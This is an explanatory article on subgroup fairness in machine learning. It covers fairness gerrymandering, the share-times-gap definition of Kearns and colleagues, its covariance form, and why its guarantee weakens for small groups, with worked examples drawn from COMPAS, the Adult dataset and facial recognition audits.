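# Subgroup fairness and the protection of small groups

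## Why can a classifier look fair to every group and still be unfair to some people?

Subgroup fairness is a standard for automated decisions about people. It requires a decision rule to treat a very large number of overlapping groups alike, including groups that combine several attributes such as race, sex and age. Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu proposed it in 2017 in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. At the time, learned decision rules were spreading in policing, sentencing and lending, and researchers mostly tested them for fairness on a few broad groups. The standard tolerates larger disparities in smaller groups, and critics object to this in particular.

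### Statistical parity and the false positive rate

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past data, that gives each person a yes or no decision. Computer scientists call the yes a positive label, whether or not it benefits the person. A positive label from a lender means a loan, while one from a tool that predicts reoffending may mean a longer stay in jail.

Protected attributes are characteristics on which law or policy forbids discrimination. According to *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023), EU private anti-discrimination law covers racial and ethnic origin, sex, religion and belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. A marginal group is everyone who shares one value of one protected attribute, such as women. An intersectional group combines values of several attributes, such as Black women over 60.

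Group fairness, also known as statistical fairness, requires some statistic of the classifier to be roughly equal across all protected groups. The simplest choice is the share of people who receive a positive label, which gives the condition called statistical parity. Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply for a loan, and the classifier approves 40 of the men. Statistical parity then requires it to approve 20 of the women, so that both groups have an approval rate of 40%.

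Statistical parity does not depend on whether the right 20 women get the loans. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (de Raaij, 2026), illustrates this with two groups, each with two qualified and two unqualified people. The classifier labels everyone in the first group correctly and everyone in the second group incorrectly. Half of each group receives a positive label, so statistical parity holds exactly.

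The false positive rate, which is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier labels positive, does show this difference. In the lecture-note example, the truly negative people are the unqualified ones, and the rate is 0% in the first group and 100% in the second. When a positive label is harmful, the false positive rate measures how often people who should have been labelled negative are harmed. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In figures from the news organisation ProPublica, which de Raaij reproduces, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of African American defendants who did not go on to reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

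Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness definitions but not settled on one. Kearns and colleagues stress that the statistical definitions have a practical advantage, because an auditor can check them by estimating one number for each group, without assuming anything about the underlying population.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns and colleagues begin with a population split evenly by race and evenly by sex, with the two attributes independent, so Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of it. A classifier gives a positive label to all Black men and all white women, and to nobody else.

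| Share labelled positive | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All four marginal groups have a rate of 50%, the same as the overall rate. The classifier therefore passes separate checks on race and sex, even though race and sex together determine every decision. Comparing false positive rates by race and by sex would not reveal the problem either. If a random half of each quarter is truly negative, the table is the same for truly negative people alone, and every truly negative Black man still gets a positive label.

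The effect does not depend on the even split. Roy and colleagues imagine a police raid with 100 suspects: 40 Black men and 20 each of Black women, white men and white women. A classifier flags 30 of the Black men and all 20 white women as drug traffickers. It therefore flags 50% of men (30 of 60), women (20 of 40), Black suspects (30 of 60) and white suspects (20 of 40). Yet it flags 100% of white women, 75% of Black men and none of the Black women or white men.

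Both examples work because a marginal group's rate is the average of the rates of the intersectional groups inside it, weighted by their sizes, so a high rate in one can offset a low rate in another. However, equal rates across the intersectional groups do imply equal rates across the marginal groups, as Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*. For example, if Black women and white women both have the overall rate, then so do women as a whole.

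Kearns and colleagues use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for cases where a classifier appears fair on each protected group but badly violates the same requirement on some combination of them. The term comes from electoral politics, where a party can draw district boundaries to pack its opponents' voters into one place. *Combatting 'Fairness Gerrymandering' with Socially Conscious Algorithms* (Lerner, 2018) describes a deliberate case, in which a racist country club owner complies with advertising rules by showing the club's advertisements only to minorities who live far away and could not afford the dues.

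This can happen without anyone intending it. A training procedure searches for the most accurate classifier that meets its constraints, and a constraint on the average for women does not restrict the distribution among women. Kearns and colleagues found the same pattern in real data after equalising false positive rates on each attribute separately.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) described this problem before it had a name, warning in *Fairness Through Awareness* that statistical parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. The problem appeared in law even earlier. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, discusses a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors over its seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later seniority-based layoff. The court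 refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of Black women as a group distinct from Black people or women.

A group's average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some of its members. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the face search software in the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory searched for people who had no image in the test database and counted how often the software returned a match anyway. At one setting of the match threshold, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black subjects overall, but 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. This is not gerrymandering in the strict sense, because the overall rates for men and women also differed (1.5% and 3.8%), and at a stricter threshold there were no false positives. But at the first setting, an audit by race alone would have greatly understated the false positive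 rate for Black women.

### Fairness to individuals

Another approach starts from pairs of people instead of groups. Individual fairness, in the version of Dwork and colleagues, requires a classifier to treat any two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. The classifier may use chance, so it assigns to each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. A metric d(x, y) states how far apart two people are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The requirement is that, for every pair,

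D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is a distance between distributions. For a yes or no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. Given a metric that ignores race and sex, this condition rules out the classifier in the table above, because a Black woman and a white woman with the same record would be at distance zero.

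Dwork and colleagues count access to the similarity metric among the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants with the same years of experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. An employer who has not thought about such cases in advance has no good way to say how far apart the two are. De Raaij mentions asking randomly chosen people how similar two individuals seem and learning a metric from their replies, though the metric would carry over any prejudice in those replies.

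A metric also does not guarantee equal treatment of groups. Dwork and colleagues describe a minority that makes up a tenth of the population and falls mostly into a cluster with low credit scores. Because the metric places this cluster far from everyone else, the condition allows its members to receive very different loan offers from the rest of the population.

A second version of individual fairness, which Kearns and colleagues take from earlier work by Joseph and others, forbids favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one. For yes or no decisions, this amounts to equal false positive rates across groups of one person each. It needs no similarity metric, but it requires assumptions about how people's true labels arise. Group fairness avoids such assumptions, but its guarantee applies only to the average member of each group.

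### Why fairness cannot extend to every set of people

Adding more groups to a fairness check cannot protect everyone, because group statistics can't be made equal across every possible group. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 30 of 600 truly negative people positive. Its false positive rate is 5% overall, but 100% if those 30 people are treated as a group. The same problem arises for any classifier that makes mistakes. Under statistical parity, even a flawless classifier would fail, because the people it accepts form a group with an acceptance rate of 100%.

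Kearns and colleagues describe such a complaint as overfitting a fairness constraint. The 30 people may have nothing in common except the errors, and nobody could have named the group before seeing the decisions. A fresh sample might contain no corresponding group to protect. A workable standard therefore has to define its groups beforehand, by rules that refer to protected attributes.

### How many groups, and how many people in each

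The obvious groups to check are intersections of attributes, but their number grows quickly. With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^d combinations that specify every attribute: 8 for three attributes, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. If any union of these combinations also counts as a group, there are 2^(2^d) groups, which is more than four billion for five attributes.

Real attributes often have more than two values. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 intersectional groups for a European audit, assuming three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities (2³ × 3 × 9 × 12). They think the number may be conservative, since Europe has more ethnic groups and nationalities than that and the count leaves out age. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy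 Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) lists six religions, seven races, twenty countries of origin and three sexual orientations, which make 2,520 groups, and objects that it is unclear where the subdividing should stop.

If an audit sample of 10,000 people were spread evenly over 2,592 groups, each group would have about four people. Real groups are far less even in size. Roy and colleagues examined Adult, a standard dataset of about 45,000 people used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They split it into just eight groups by race, sex and age, with two values for each. Older white men numbered 22,856, just over half the dataset. There were 555 young Black women, or 1.23%, and nine of them earned more than $50,000. Any estimate of how well a classifier recognises high earners among young Black women is based on those nine people, so changing the decision for one of them changes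 the estimate by 11 percentage points.

For this reason, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects treating every intersection of protected attributes as a new protected attribute and applying the usual methods. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the problem that as groups become finer, sampling uncertainty eventually exceeds the disparity being measured.

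The number of groups is less of an obstacle than it looks, because what matters statistically is how flexibly the family of groups can divide a population. The usual measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the size of the largest set of people that the family can divide in every possible way, meaning that for any subset of them, some group in the family includes everyone in that subset and no one else from the set.

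The groups "everyone older than t", for every possible age t, form an infinite family. This family can include or exclude any one person, but it cannot divide two people of different ages in every way, because any group that includes a 30-year-old also includes a 50-year-old. Its VC dimension is therefore 1. Groups with both a lower and an upper age limit have VC dimension 2, since no age range can include the youngest and oldest of three people while leaving out the one in between. A finite family of N groups has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, so the 2,592 European groups have a VC dimension of at most 11. The family of all conceivable sets can divide any number of people in every way, so it always contains the set of people the classifier got wrong.

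Kearns and colleagues restrict their standard to families of groups with bounded VC dimension. With a large enough sample, one can then check all the groups reliably at once, even if there are infinitely many, without making assumptions about the population. But such a sample reliably estimates only each group's disparity multiplied by the group's share of the population, so the rate inside a group of four people remains as uncertain as before.

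## What does subgroup fairness require of a classifier?

Subgroup fairness limits that same product of disparity and share. It protects a set of groups called the group family, written G. Each group g in G is a yes-or-no rule on the protected attributes, such as "female and over 60". The classifier may use other information about a person, such as past purchases, but the group definitions do not. An auditor therefore needs only each person's protected attributes and the classifier's decision about them, plus the true label when checking error rates. Kearns and colleagues add that the auditor need not know that other data exist, as when a credit scoring company uses proprietary features.

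### A minimum share and a maximum gap

The definition has two versions. The first, from November 2017, sets a minimum share α_min and a maximum gap β_max. A classifier D satisfies the statistical parity form if

|Pr[D = 1 | g = 1] − Pr[D = 1]| ≤ β_max

for every group g that contains at least α_min of the population and leaves at least α_min outside it. Here Pr[D = 1] is the overall rate of positive decisions, and Pr[D = 1 | g = 1] is the rate inside the group. The absolute difference between the two is the group's gap. If the classifier makes some decisions by chance, the probabilities include that chance as well.

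Suppose α_min is 10%, β_max is 5 percentage points, and a lender approves 40% of all applicants. If a group in the family makes up between 10% and 90% of applicants, the lender must approve between 35% and 45% of that group. The definition does not restrict the approval rate for a group that makes up 9.9% of applicants. Kearns and colleagues introduced both limits to allow for sampling error.

### Share times gap

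By April 2018 a revised version of the paper had replaced the two limits with a single tolerance, γ. Write α(g) = Pr[g = 1] for the group's share and β(g) for its gap. The classifier satisfies the statistical parity form if, for every group g in the family,

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ.

The factor α(g) is the size weight. The experiments in the 2017 version already scored each group by its share times its gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, call this product the group's γ-unfairness. Gohar and Cheng (2023) note in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* that the worst group in the family determines the classifier's score, so the classifier fails if even one group violates the requirement.

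The table shows the largest gap each version allows at different group sizes. It uses γ = 0.005, one of the settings in the 2018 experiments. For the earlier version, it uses the limits from the lending example, which also multiply to 0.005.

| Group share | People, out of 100,000 | Largest gap allowed by γ = 0.005 | Largest gap allowed by α_min = 10%, β_max = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 1 point | 5 points |
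| 10% | 10,000 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2% | 2,000 | 25 points | no limit |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50 points | no limit |
| 0.5% | 500 | 100 points | no limit |

With these settings, the later version is at least as strict as the earlier one for groups of every size. It is stricter for large groups and also applies to groups that the earlier version did not cover. This holds whenever γ equals α_min times β_max.

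However, the definition does not protect groups below a certain size. Two rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so at γ = 0.005 any group with a share of 0.5% or less meets the condition automatically. Depending on the overall rate, this cutoff can be as high as 1%. If a lender approves half of all applicants, for example, no group's approval rate can differ from the overall rate by more than 50 points, so any group with a share of up to 1% meets the condition automatically. Young Black women make up 1.23% of the Adult income dataset, just above that cutoff. The largest gap allowed for them is about 41 points, so a classifier that accepts 40% of everyone could reject all of them and still meet the condition.

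Because the gap is measured in percentage points, a classifier with a low overall rate can treat larger groups severely too and still satisfy the definition. Suppose a lender approves 5% of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of them. The group's gap is 5 points and the product is exactly 0.005, which is within the tolerance. The same lender could instead approve up to 10% of the group. The definition treats rates above and below the overall rate alike, so a group that does unusually well can also cause a violation.

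Subgroup fairness also does not require a classifier to be accurate. A classifier that rejects everyone has the same rate in every group and satisfies the definition with γ = 0. In practice, developers look for the most accurate classifier within a given tolerance γ, and a smaller γ generally lowers accuracy. Kearns and colleagues regard the balance between fairness and accuracy as a policy question for domain experts and stakeholders, and expect the answer to differ between settings such as online advertising and criminal sentencing.

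### The false positive form

The second form of the definition replaces the rate of positive decisions with the false positive rate. Writing y = 0 for a true label of negative, the share and the gap become

α_FP(g) = Pr[g = 1 and y = 0],

β_FP(g) = |Pr[D = 1 | g = 1, y = 0] − Pr[D = 1 | y = 0]|,

and their product must again be at most γ for every group. The 2017 version likewise applied its minimum share to the truly negative members of a group and of its complement. Kearns and colleagues treat false negative rates, the share of truly positive people whom the classifier labels negative, as the mirror image. Later papers often abbreviate the names: *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, for example, writes SPSF for statistical parity subgroup fairness and FPSF for the false positive form.

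The share in this form is the fraction of the whole population that belongs to the group and is truly negative, so two groups of equal size can get very different protection. For example, two groups might each have 10,000 people in a population of 100,000. If 8,000 members of the first group are truly negative, its share is 8%, and γ = 0.005 allows a gap of 6.25 percentage points. If only 2,000 members of the second group are truly negative, its share is 2%, and the allowed gap is 25 points. With a tool that predicts reoffending, members of a group who do not reoffend therefore get weaker protection when more of the group's other members are recorded as reoffending.

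This also affects how to read published values of γ. In a 2018 experiment, Kearns and colleagues reduced the largest product from 0.026 to less than 0.005, which they describe as cutting a 26-point difference in false positive rates to less than 5 points for a group comprising 10% of the population. Strictly, those figures apply when the group's truly negative members make up 10% of the population. If the whole group makes up 10% and half its members are truly negative, the same products correspond to gaps of 52 points and just under 10.

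### The product as a covariance

For statistical parity, the product of share and gap equals a standard statistical quantity, the covariance between the decision and group membership. Leave out the absolute value for a moment and multiply out:

Pr[g = 1] × (Pr[D = 1 | g = 1] − Pr[D = 1])

= Pr[D = 1 and g = 1] − Pr[g = 1] × Pr[D = 1].

Now treat D and g as numbers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first term on the second line is the average of D × g, and the second is the average of D times the average of g. The difference between them is the definition of covariance, so

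α(g) × β(g) = |Cov(D, g)|.

In the false positive form, the product is the absolute covariance among truly negative people, multiplied by their fraction of the population.

Researchers had already used covariance to measure fairness towards single groups. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (2022) states that statistical parity is equivalent to zero covariance between the decision and membership in each group. *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection* (2019) calls a classifier "ρ-fair" if the absolute covariance is at most ρ, which is the γ condition for one group. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) describes reducing this covariance as a common approach and traces it to work from 2017. Subgroup fairness applies the same limit to every group in a large family.

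A group and its complement therefore always have the same score, because replacing g with 1 − g only reverses the sign of the covariance. Suppose a lender approves 40% of all applicants but only 31% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. The group's gap is 9 points, and multiplying it by the group's share of applicants gives 0.009. The lender approves 41% of everyone else, so the other 90% of applicants have a gap of 1 point, which gives the same product. Kearns and colleagues assume that the family contains the complement of every group in it, and with the size weight these extra groups never change the result.

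The covariance also limits the useful values of γ. For two yes-or-no quantities, it cannot exceed 1/4 in absolute value, and it reaches 1/4 only when each is a yes for half the population and they always agree or always disagree. A tolerance of 0.25 would therefore allow any classifier. The 2018 experiments used tolerances between 0 and 0.03.

### The product as a head count

Multiplying the product by the size of the population gives the difference between the number of positive decisions a group received and the number it would have received at the overall rate. In a population of 100,000, γ = 0.005 allows any group to have up to 500 positive decisions too many or too few.

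Suppose again that the overall approval rate is 40%. A group of 10,000 people would get 4,000 approvals at that rate, and the definition allows anything from 3,500 to 4,500. A group of 1,000 would get 400, and the definition allows anything from none to 900. A group of 500 would get 200, and the definition allows any number of approvals. In the false positive form, a group can have up to 500 false positives too many or too few.

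With the size weight, every misallocated decision thus counts the same, whatever the size of the group. The definition limits the number of such decisions in a group, but each member's risk depends on their rate. Moral objections to the weight start from this difference between number and rate.

### Why the choice of groups matters

Small groups can still be protected together. If groups share no members, the covariance of their union is the sum of their covariances, so excess decisions in several groups add up.

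Suppose a city of 100,000 has ten ethnic minorities of 400 people each, and a classifier flags 10% of all residents for investigation but 60% of each minority. Each minority is 0.4% of the population and has a gap of 50 points. Multiplying the share by the gap gives 0.002, or 200 excess flags per minority. All ten groups pass at a tolerance of γ = 0.005. Their union has 4,000 members and the same gap, so its product is 0.02, four times the tolerance. The classifier therefore fails if the family of groups includes "member of any of the ten minorities", but it may well pass if the family lists only the separate ethnicities.

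*COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives a more extreme case, with eight binary attributes and 256 people, one for each combination of values. An algorithm puts everyone with a 0 on the first attribute into one cluster and everyone else into another. If being in the first cluster counts as a positive decision, each combination has a share of 1/256 and a gap of 50 points. The product of the two is 1/512, or about 0.002, so every combination passes at γ = 0.005. Yet the first attribute determines every decision, and the marginal group it defines has a product of 1/4, the largest possible. As the number of attributes grows, each combination's product shrinks towards zero, while the marginal group's product stays at 1/4.

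Exact equality across the combinations implies equality across the marginal groups. But a tolerance for each combination does not guarantee the same tolerance for the marginal groups, because 128 small deviations in the same direction add up to a large one. A family of groups meant to protect marginal groups should therefore include them explicitly.

When groups are combined, deviations in opposite directions cancel, as in fairness gerrymandering. If only Black men and white women receive positive labels, as in the example, Black men have a covariance of +1/8 and Black women −1/8, so the covariance for Black people as a whole is zero. The disparity is visible in a family that includes the four intersectional groups, since each has a covariance of +1/8 or −1/8. The group "Black men and white women together" has a covariance of 1/4, but only a family that allows that union includes it.

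Kearns and colleagues discuss two main kinds of family of subgroups. The first consists of conjunctions, which join conditions with "and". Their example, which cites a 2017 ProPublica investigation, is Facebook's hate speech policy, which protected Black women as a class of their own because race and gender were both protected attributes. The second consists of linear threshold functions. Such a function gives each protected attribute a weight, adds up the weighted values for each person, and includes everyone whose total reaches a cut-off.

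Threshold functions can express many unions of groups. If each of the ten ethnicities is a separate yes-or-no attribute, giving each a weight of 1 and setting the cut-off at 1 produces the group "member of any of the ten". A weight of 0 leaves an ethnicity out, which helps if the classifier harms five of the minorities and favours the other five. But no choice of weights on race and sex alone can pick out Black men and white women while excluding everyone else, so threshold functions can still miss the group with the largest violation.

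*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) makes the choice of unions an explicit part of the definition. The developer chooses a collection of sets of attribute combinations, and the classifier must be fair with respect to each set. If the collection contains only single combinations, the requirement is ordinary subgroup fairness. To handle sparse data, the paper recommends including only large sets, and developers can add any union they care about.

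Including every possible union would make the standard much stronger. With separate groups, each has its own allowance of 500 decisions in the city of 100,000. If all unions count, the combinations with above-average rates must share a single allowance of 500, because their union is a protected group. The combinations with below-average rates must share another. The average gap across all combinations, weighted by their size, can therefore be at most 2γ, or 1 percentage point. However, the family of groups also becomes far richer. Its VC dimension equals the number of combinations that occur in the population, and the amount of data needed grows accordingly.

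Unions do not help a small group that the classifier treats worse than everyone else. If the classifier flags 60% of one minority of 400 people and flags every other group at close to the overall rate, adding those groups to the union barely changes the covariance. It stays near 0.002, so the classifier passes at γ = 0.005 whichever family of groups the auditor chooses.

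## Why does the guarantee weaken as a group gets smaller?

Kearns and colleagues justify the tolerance for small groups on statistical grounds. An auditor usually has only a sample of decisions, and needs enough members of a group in that sample to estimate the group's rate in the whole population. A rich family of groups includes some so small that no realistic sample contains enough of their members, so nobody could check a definition that demanded equal precision for all. The tolerance therefore has to grow as groups shrink, but sampling error doesn't explain why it grows as fast as it does, because the error in a group's rate grows more slowly.

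### One margin of error for all groups

The formal support is a uniform convergence theorem, which bounds the sampling error for every group at once. Suppose the auditor draws m people independently from the population. With high probability, the product of share and gap in the sample is within ε of the true product, for every group in the family G and every classifier in the set H from which the developer chooses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this requires

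m ≈ (VC(H) + VC(G)) / ε²

people, where VC(H) and VC(G) are the VC dimensions of the classifiers and the groups. Halving ε takes four times as many people. The same result holds for the false positive form.

The formula includes the classifiers because training picks one after looking at the data, so the bound has to cover every classifier it might pick. For an auditor who checks a single fixed classifier, the bound has to cover only the groups. Kearns and colleagues put the sample size needed for 2^d groups on the order of d/ε², so it rises only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, estimating the probability of one event to within 0.005 with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 people. Estimating 2,592 events at once, one for each group in the European audit, takes about 231,000. For the related task of training a classifier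 that performs well on every group, *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves a lower bound of the same form as the formula above.

The proof treats "in the group and labelled positive" as a single event. As in the covariance formula, the probability of this event minus the product of the share and the overall rate equals the share times the gap, up to sign. An auditor who knows all three probabilities (the joint event, the share and the overall rate) to within a small error knows the share times the gap to within about three times that error.

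The joint events are not a much richer family than the groups and classifiers are separately. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a family of VC dimension d can divide m people in at most about m^d ways. Each joint event combines one division by a classifier with one division by a group, which gives at most about m^(VC(H) + VC(G)) combinations. For large m this is far fewer than the 2^m possible divisions, so the VC dimension of the joint events is at most about the sum of the other two, again leaving out logarithms. The usual error bound for a family of limited VC dimension then applies.

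The guarantee adds nothing for very small groups. If ε = 0.005, for example, a group that makes up less than 0.5% of both the sample and the population has a product below 0.005 in both, even without the guarantee.

Dividing the product by the share gives the gap, so an error of ε in the product becomes an error of ε/α in the gap. The proof in the 2017 version of the paper uses this division, and its bound on the error in a group's rate contains the factor 1/α_min. Because γ/α has the same form as ε/α, the margins of error at ε = 0.005 equal the gaps that subgroup fairness allows at γ = 0.005, including 50 percentage points for a 1% group. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) also trace the size weight to this theorem in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. On this reasoning, the definition allows each group a gap as large as sampling error alone might have produced.

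### Sampling error inside a group

However, ε/α is only an upper limit on the error, and for small groups it is a very loose one. The error in a group's rate can also be calculated directly. In a sample of n people, a group with share α has about nα members. If its true rate is p, the standard error of the estimated rate, meaning the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p) / (nα)).

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's share α. A group 100 times smaller therefore has a standard error 10 times larger, but its margin ε/α is 100 times larger.

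In a sample of 10,000 people, a group with a 1% share has 100 members. If the overall rate is 50%, where sampling noise is greatest, the standard error of the group's rate is 5 percentage points. If the auditor chose this group before seeing the data, an observed gap of about 10 points (1.96 standard errors) is significant at the usual 5% level.

An auditor who checks many groups needs a higher threshold. Among 1,000 groups that the classifier treats exactly alike, about 50 would exceed the 5% significance threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the auditor tests each group at the 0.005% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. It also raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.06 standard errors, which is about 20 points for the 1% group. The table compares these thresholds with the tolerance of subgroup fairness.

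| Group share | Members, out of 10,000 | Standard error of the rate | Detectable gap, one group chosen in advance | Detectable gap, 1,000 groups | Largest gap allowed by γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,500 | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 4% | 400 | 2.5 points | 5 points | 10 points | 12.5 points |
| 1% | 100 | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points | 50 points |
| 0.25% | 25 | 10 points | 20 points | 41 points | no limit |

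For the 1% group, the definition allows a gap two and a half times as large as the smallest gap an auditor could detect while checking 1,000 groups. For the largest groups, the allowed gap is smaller than the detectable one. For example, the definition limits a group that makes up a quarter of the population to a gap of 2 points, which is too small to detect among 1,000 comparisons. The allowed and detectable gaps are equal for a group that makes up about 6% of the population.

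The thresholds in the table are slightly optimistic, because a true gap exactly at the threshold produces a significant result only about half the time. To be detected four times out of five, a gap in the 1% group must be about 14 points if the auditor tests only that group, or 24 to 25 points if the auditor tests 1,000 groups. The calculation also relies on the normal approximation, which becomes unreliable in small groups; *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises an earlier test for depending on it alone. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation and gives a margin of 23 points for the 1% group across 1,000 groups, which is still less than half of what the definition allows.

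Checking more groups raises the threshold only slightly. For a million groups it is 5.45 standard errors, or 27 points for the 1% group. Bonferroni is also cautious, because it ignores the fact that groups overlap and their errors move together. Some later audits use milder corrections, such as the one in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), which limits the proportion of false alarms among the flagged groups. However, *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that in the worst case, the error must grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, even when a learner is choosing between only two classifiers.

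The guarantee has slack for small groups because the uniform convergence theorem uses one ε for every group. Large groups determine how big that ε must be, because their products are the hardest to estimate. In the sample of 10,000, the product for a group with a 25% share has a standard error of 0.0025, so γ = 0.005 is two standard errors. For the 1% group, the standard error is only 0.0005, so the same γ is ten standard errors.

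### Weighting by the square root of the share

A weight based on sampling error would multiply the gap by √α instead of α. Suppose both weights allow a gap of 5 points for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. For a 1% group, the linear weight then allows 50 points and the square-root weight about 16. For a 0.1% group, the linear weight sets no limit and the square-root weight allows 50 points. The square-root weight is more lenient for large groups. For a group that makes up half the population, it allows 2.2 points, compared with 1 point under the linear weight.

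A smaller γ tightens the limit for every group in the same proportion, so it does not have the same effect. To limit the gap to 10 points for a group that is 1% of the population, a developer would have to set γ = 0.001. That would limit the gap for a group that is half the population to 0.2 points, well below the standard error of 0.7 points for that group's rate in a sample of 10,000.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, faced the same problem when they built confidence bounds that hold for all groups at once. Estimates for tiny groups vary so much that a single margin wide enough for every group would be useless. Cherian and Candès first stabilised the errors by multiplying each one by roughly the square of the group's share. The resulting bounds were valid but, in their words, "practically unusable" for small groups, because the margin grew as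 one over the square of the share.

They then rescaled the errors so that the margin grew only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people in the group. In one simulation, they measured what proportion of the data ranges with a true prediction error below 0.5 each method could confirm were below that level. Rescaling raised the proportion from 15% to 43% with 400 data points, and from 38% to 74% with 1,600. It also made the margin somewhat wider for the largest groups. The method requires a minimum group share, 1% in their experiments, below which the margin again grows faster.

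### Share and number of people

Sampling error depends on how many members of a group are in the data, while the size weight depends on the group's share of the population. The two are easy to confuse because, in a sample of fixed size, a group's expected count is proportional to its share. If the sample grows from 10,000 people to a million, a 1% group grows from 100 members to 10,000. Its standard error falls from 5 points to half a point, and the detectable gap among 1,000 groups falls from 20 points to 2. At γ = 0.005, however, the definition still allows a gap of 50 points, because the group's share hasn't changed.

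A developer could lower γ as more data arrive, because the theorem's ε shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size. With 100 times as many people, γ could fall from 0.005 to 0.0005, which would allow the 1% group a gap of up to 5 points. But the definition does not require lowering γ, and 5 points is still more than twice the detectable gap.

In small samples, the weight can set a limit smaller than the sampling error. A group that makes up a tenth of a sample of 200 has 20 members and a standard error of 11 points. The definition allows it a gap of 5 points, so a perfectly fair classifier would often appear to violate the limit.

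The same group can be large enough for one fairness measure and far too small for another. The Adult income dataset includes 555 young Black women, and the standard error of their rate of positive decisions is at most 2.1 points. An auditor could detect a gap of about 9 points for this group even when checking 1,000 groups, far less than the 41 points that γ = 0.005 allows. But only nine of these women are high earners, so the standard error of the rate at which a classifier correctly identifies them can be as high as 17 points.

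Rates near zero are less noisy than rates near 50%. For a group of 100 applicants, the standard error is 2.2 points if a lender approves 5% of them, compared with 5 points if it approves half. If the lender's records cover every application it received, the approval rates for those applicants have no sampling error. The only uncertainty is about how the classifier will treat future applicants.

Below a certain size, however, no disparity is detectable. With an overall rate of 50%, a fair classifier has a 1 in 16 chance of giving all five members of a group the same decision. Excluding all five is therefore not significant at the 5% level, and a group needs at least six members for any disparity to be significant. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 groups, it needs at least 16. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates limits of this kind for each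 group size and overall rate. Splitting a sample of 10,000 by ten yes-or-no attributes produces 1,024 groups of about ten people each, so an auditor could not show that the classifier had excluded everyone in a group of average size. The limit is not a fixed share of the sample, since 16 people are 0.16% of a sample of 10,000 but 0.0016% of a sample of a million.

Foulds and colleagues propose a fairness definition that does not weight groups by size. They prove that, given m examples from a group, the error in its estimated rate is of order √(VC(H)/m), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the number of examples from the group, not on the group's share. The theorem covers one group at a time, so checking many groups requires a further correction.

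### Error bounds for infinite families

A Bonferroni correction needs a finite list of groups, so it does not apply directly to an infinite family such as all linear threshold functions. *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) gives a sharper theorem than the uniform convergence theorem, one that provides the square-root behaviour for infinite families too. The paper's method classifies each case by looking at similar cases, so it needs reliable estimates from small neighbourhoods.

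The proof uses a relative deviation bound, which allows less error for rarer events. In a sample of n people, the usual bound allows every event an error of about √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension. The relative bound allows an event of probability P an error of about √(P × d log n / n), plus a smaller term. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) traces bounds of this type to Vapnik and to Anthony and Shawe-Taylor, and repairs a gap in the earlier proofs.

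The event "in the group and labelled positive" has a probability of at most α, so its error is at most about √(α × d log n / n). Dividing by the share then gives

√(α × d log n / n) / α = √(d log n / (nα)).

The error falls with the square root of nα, the expected number of group members in the sample. With high probability, this holds for every group in the family at once.

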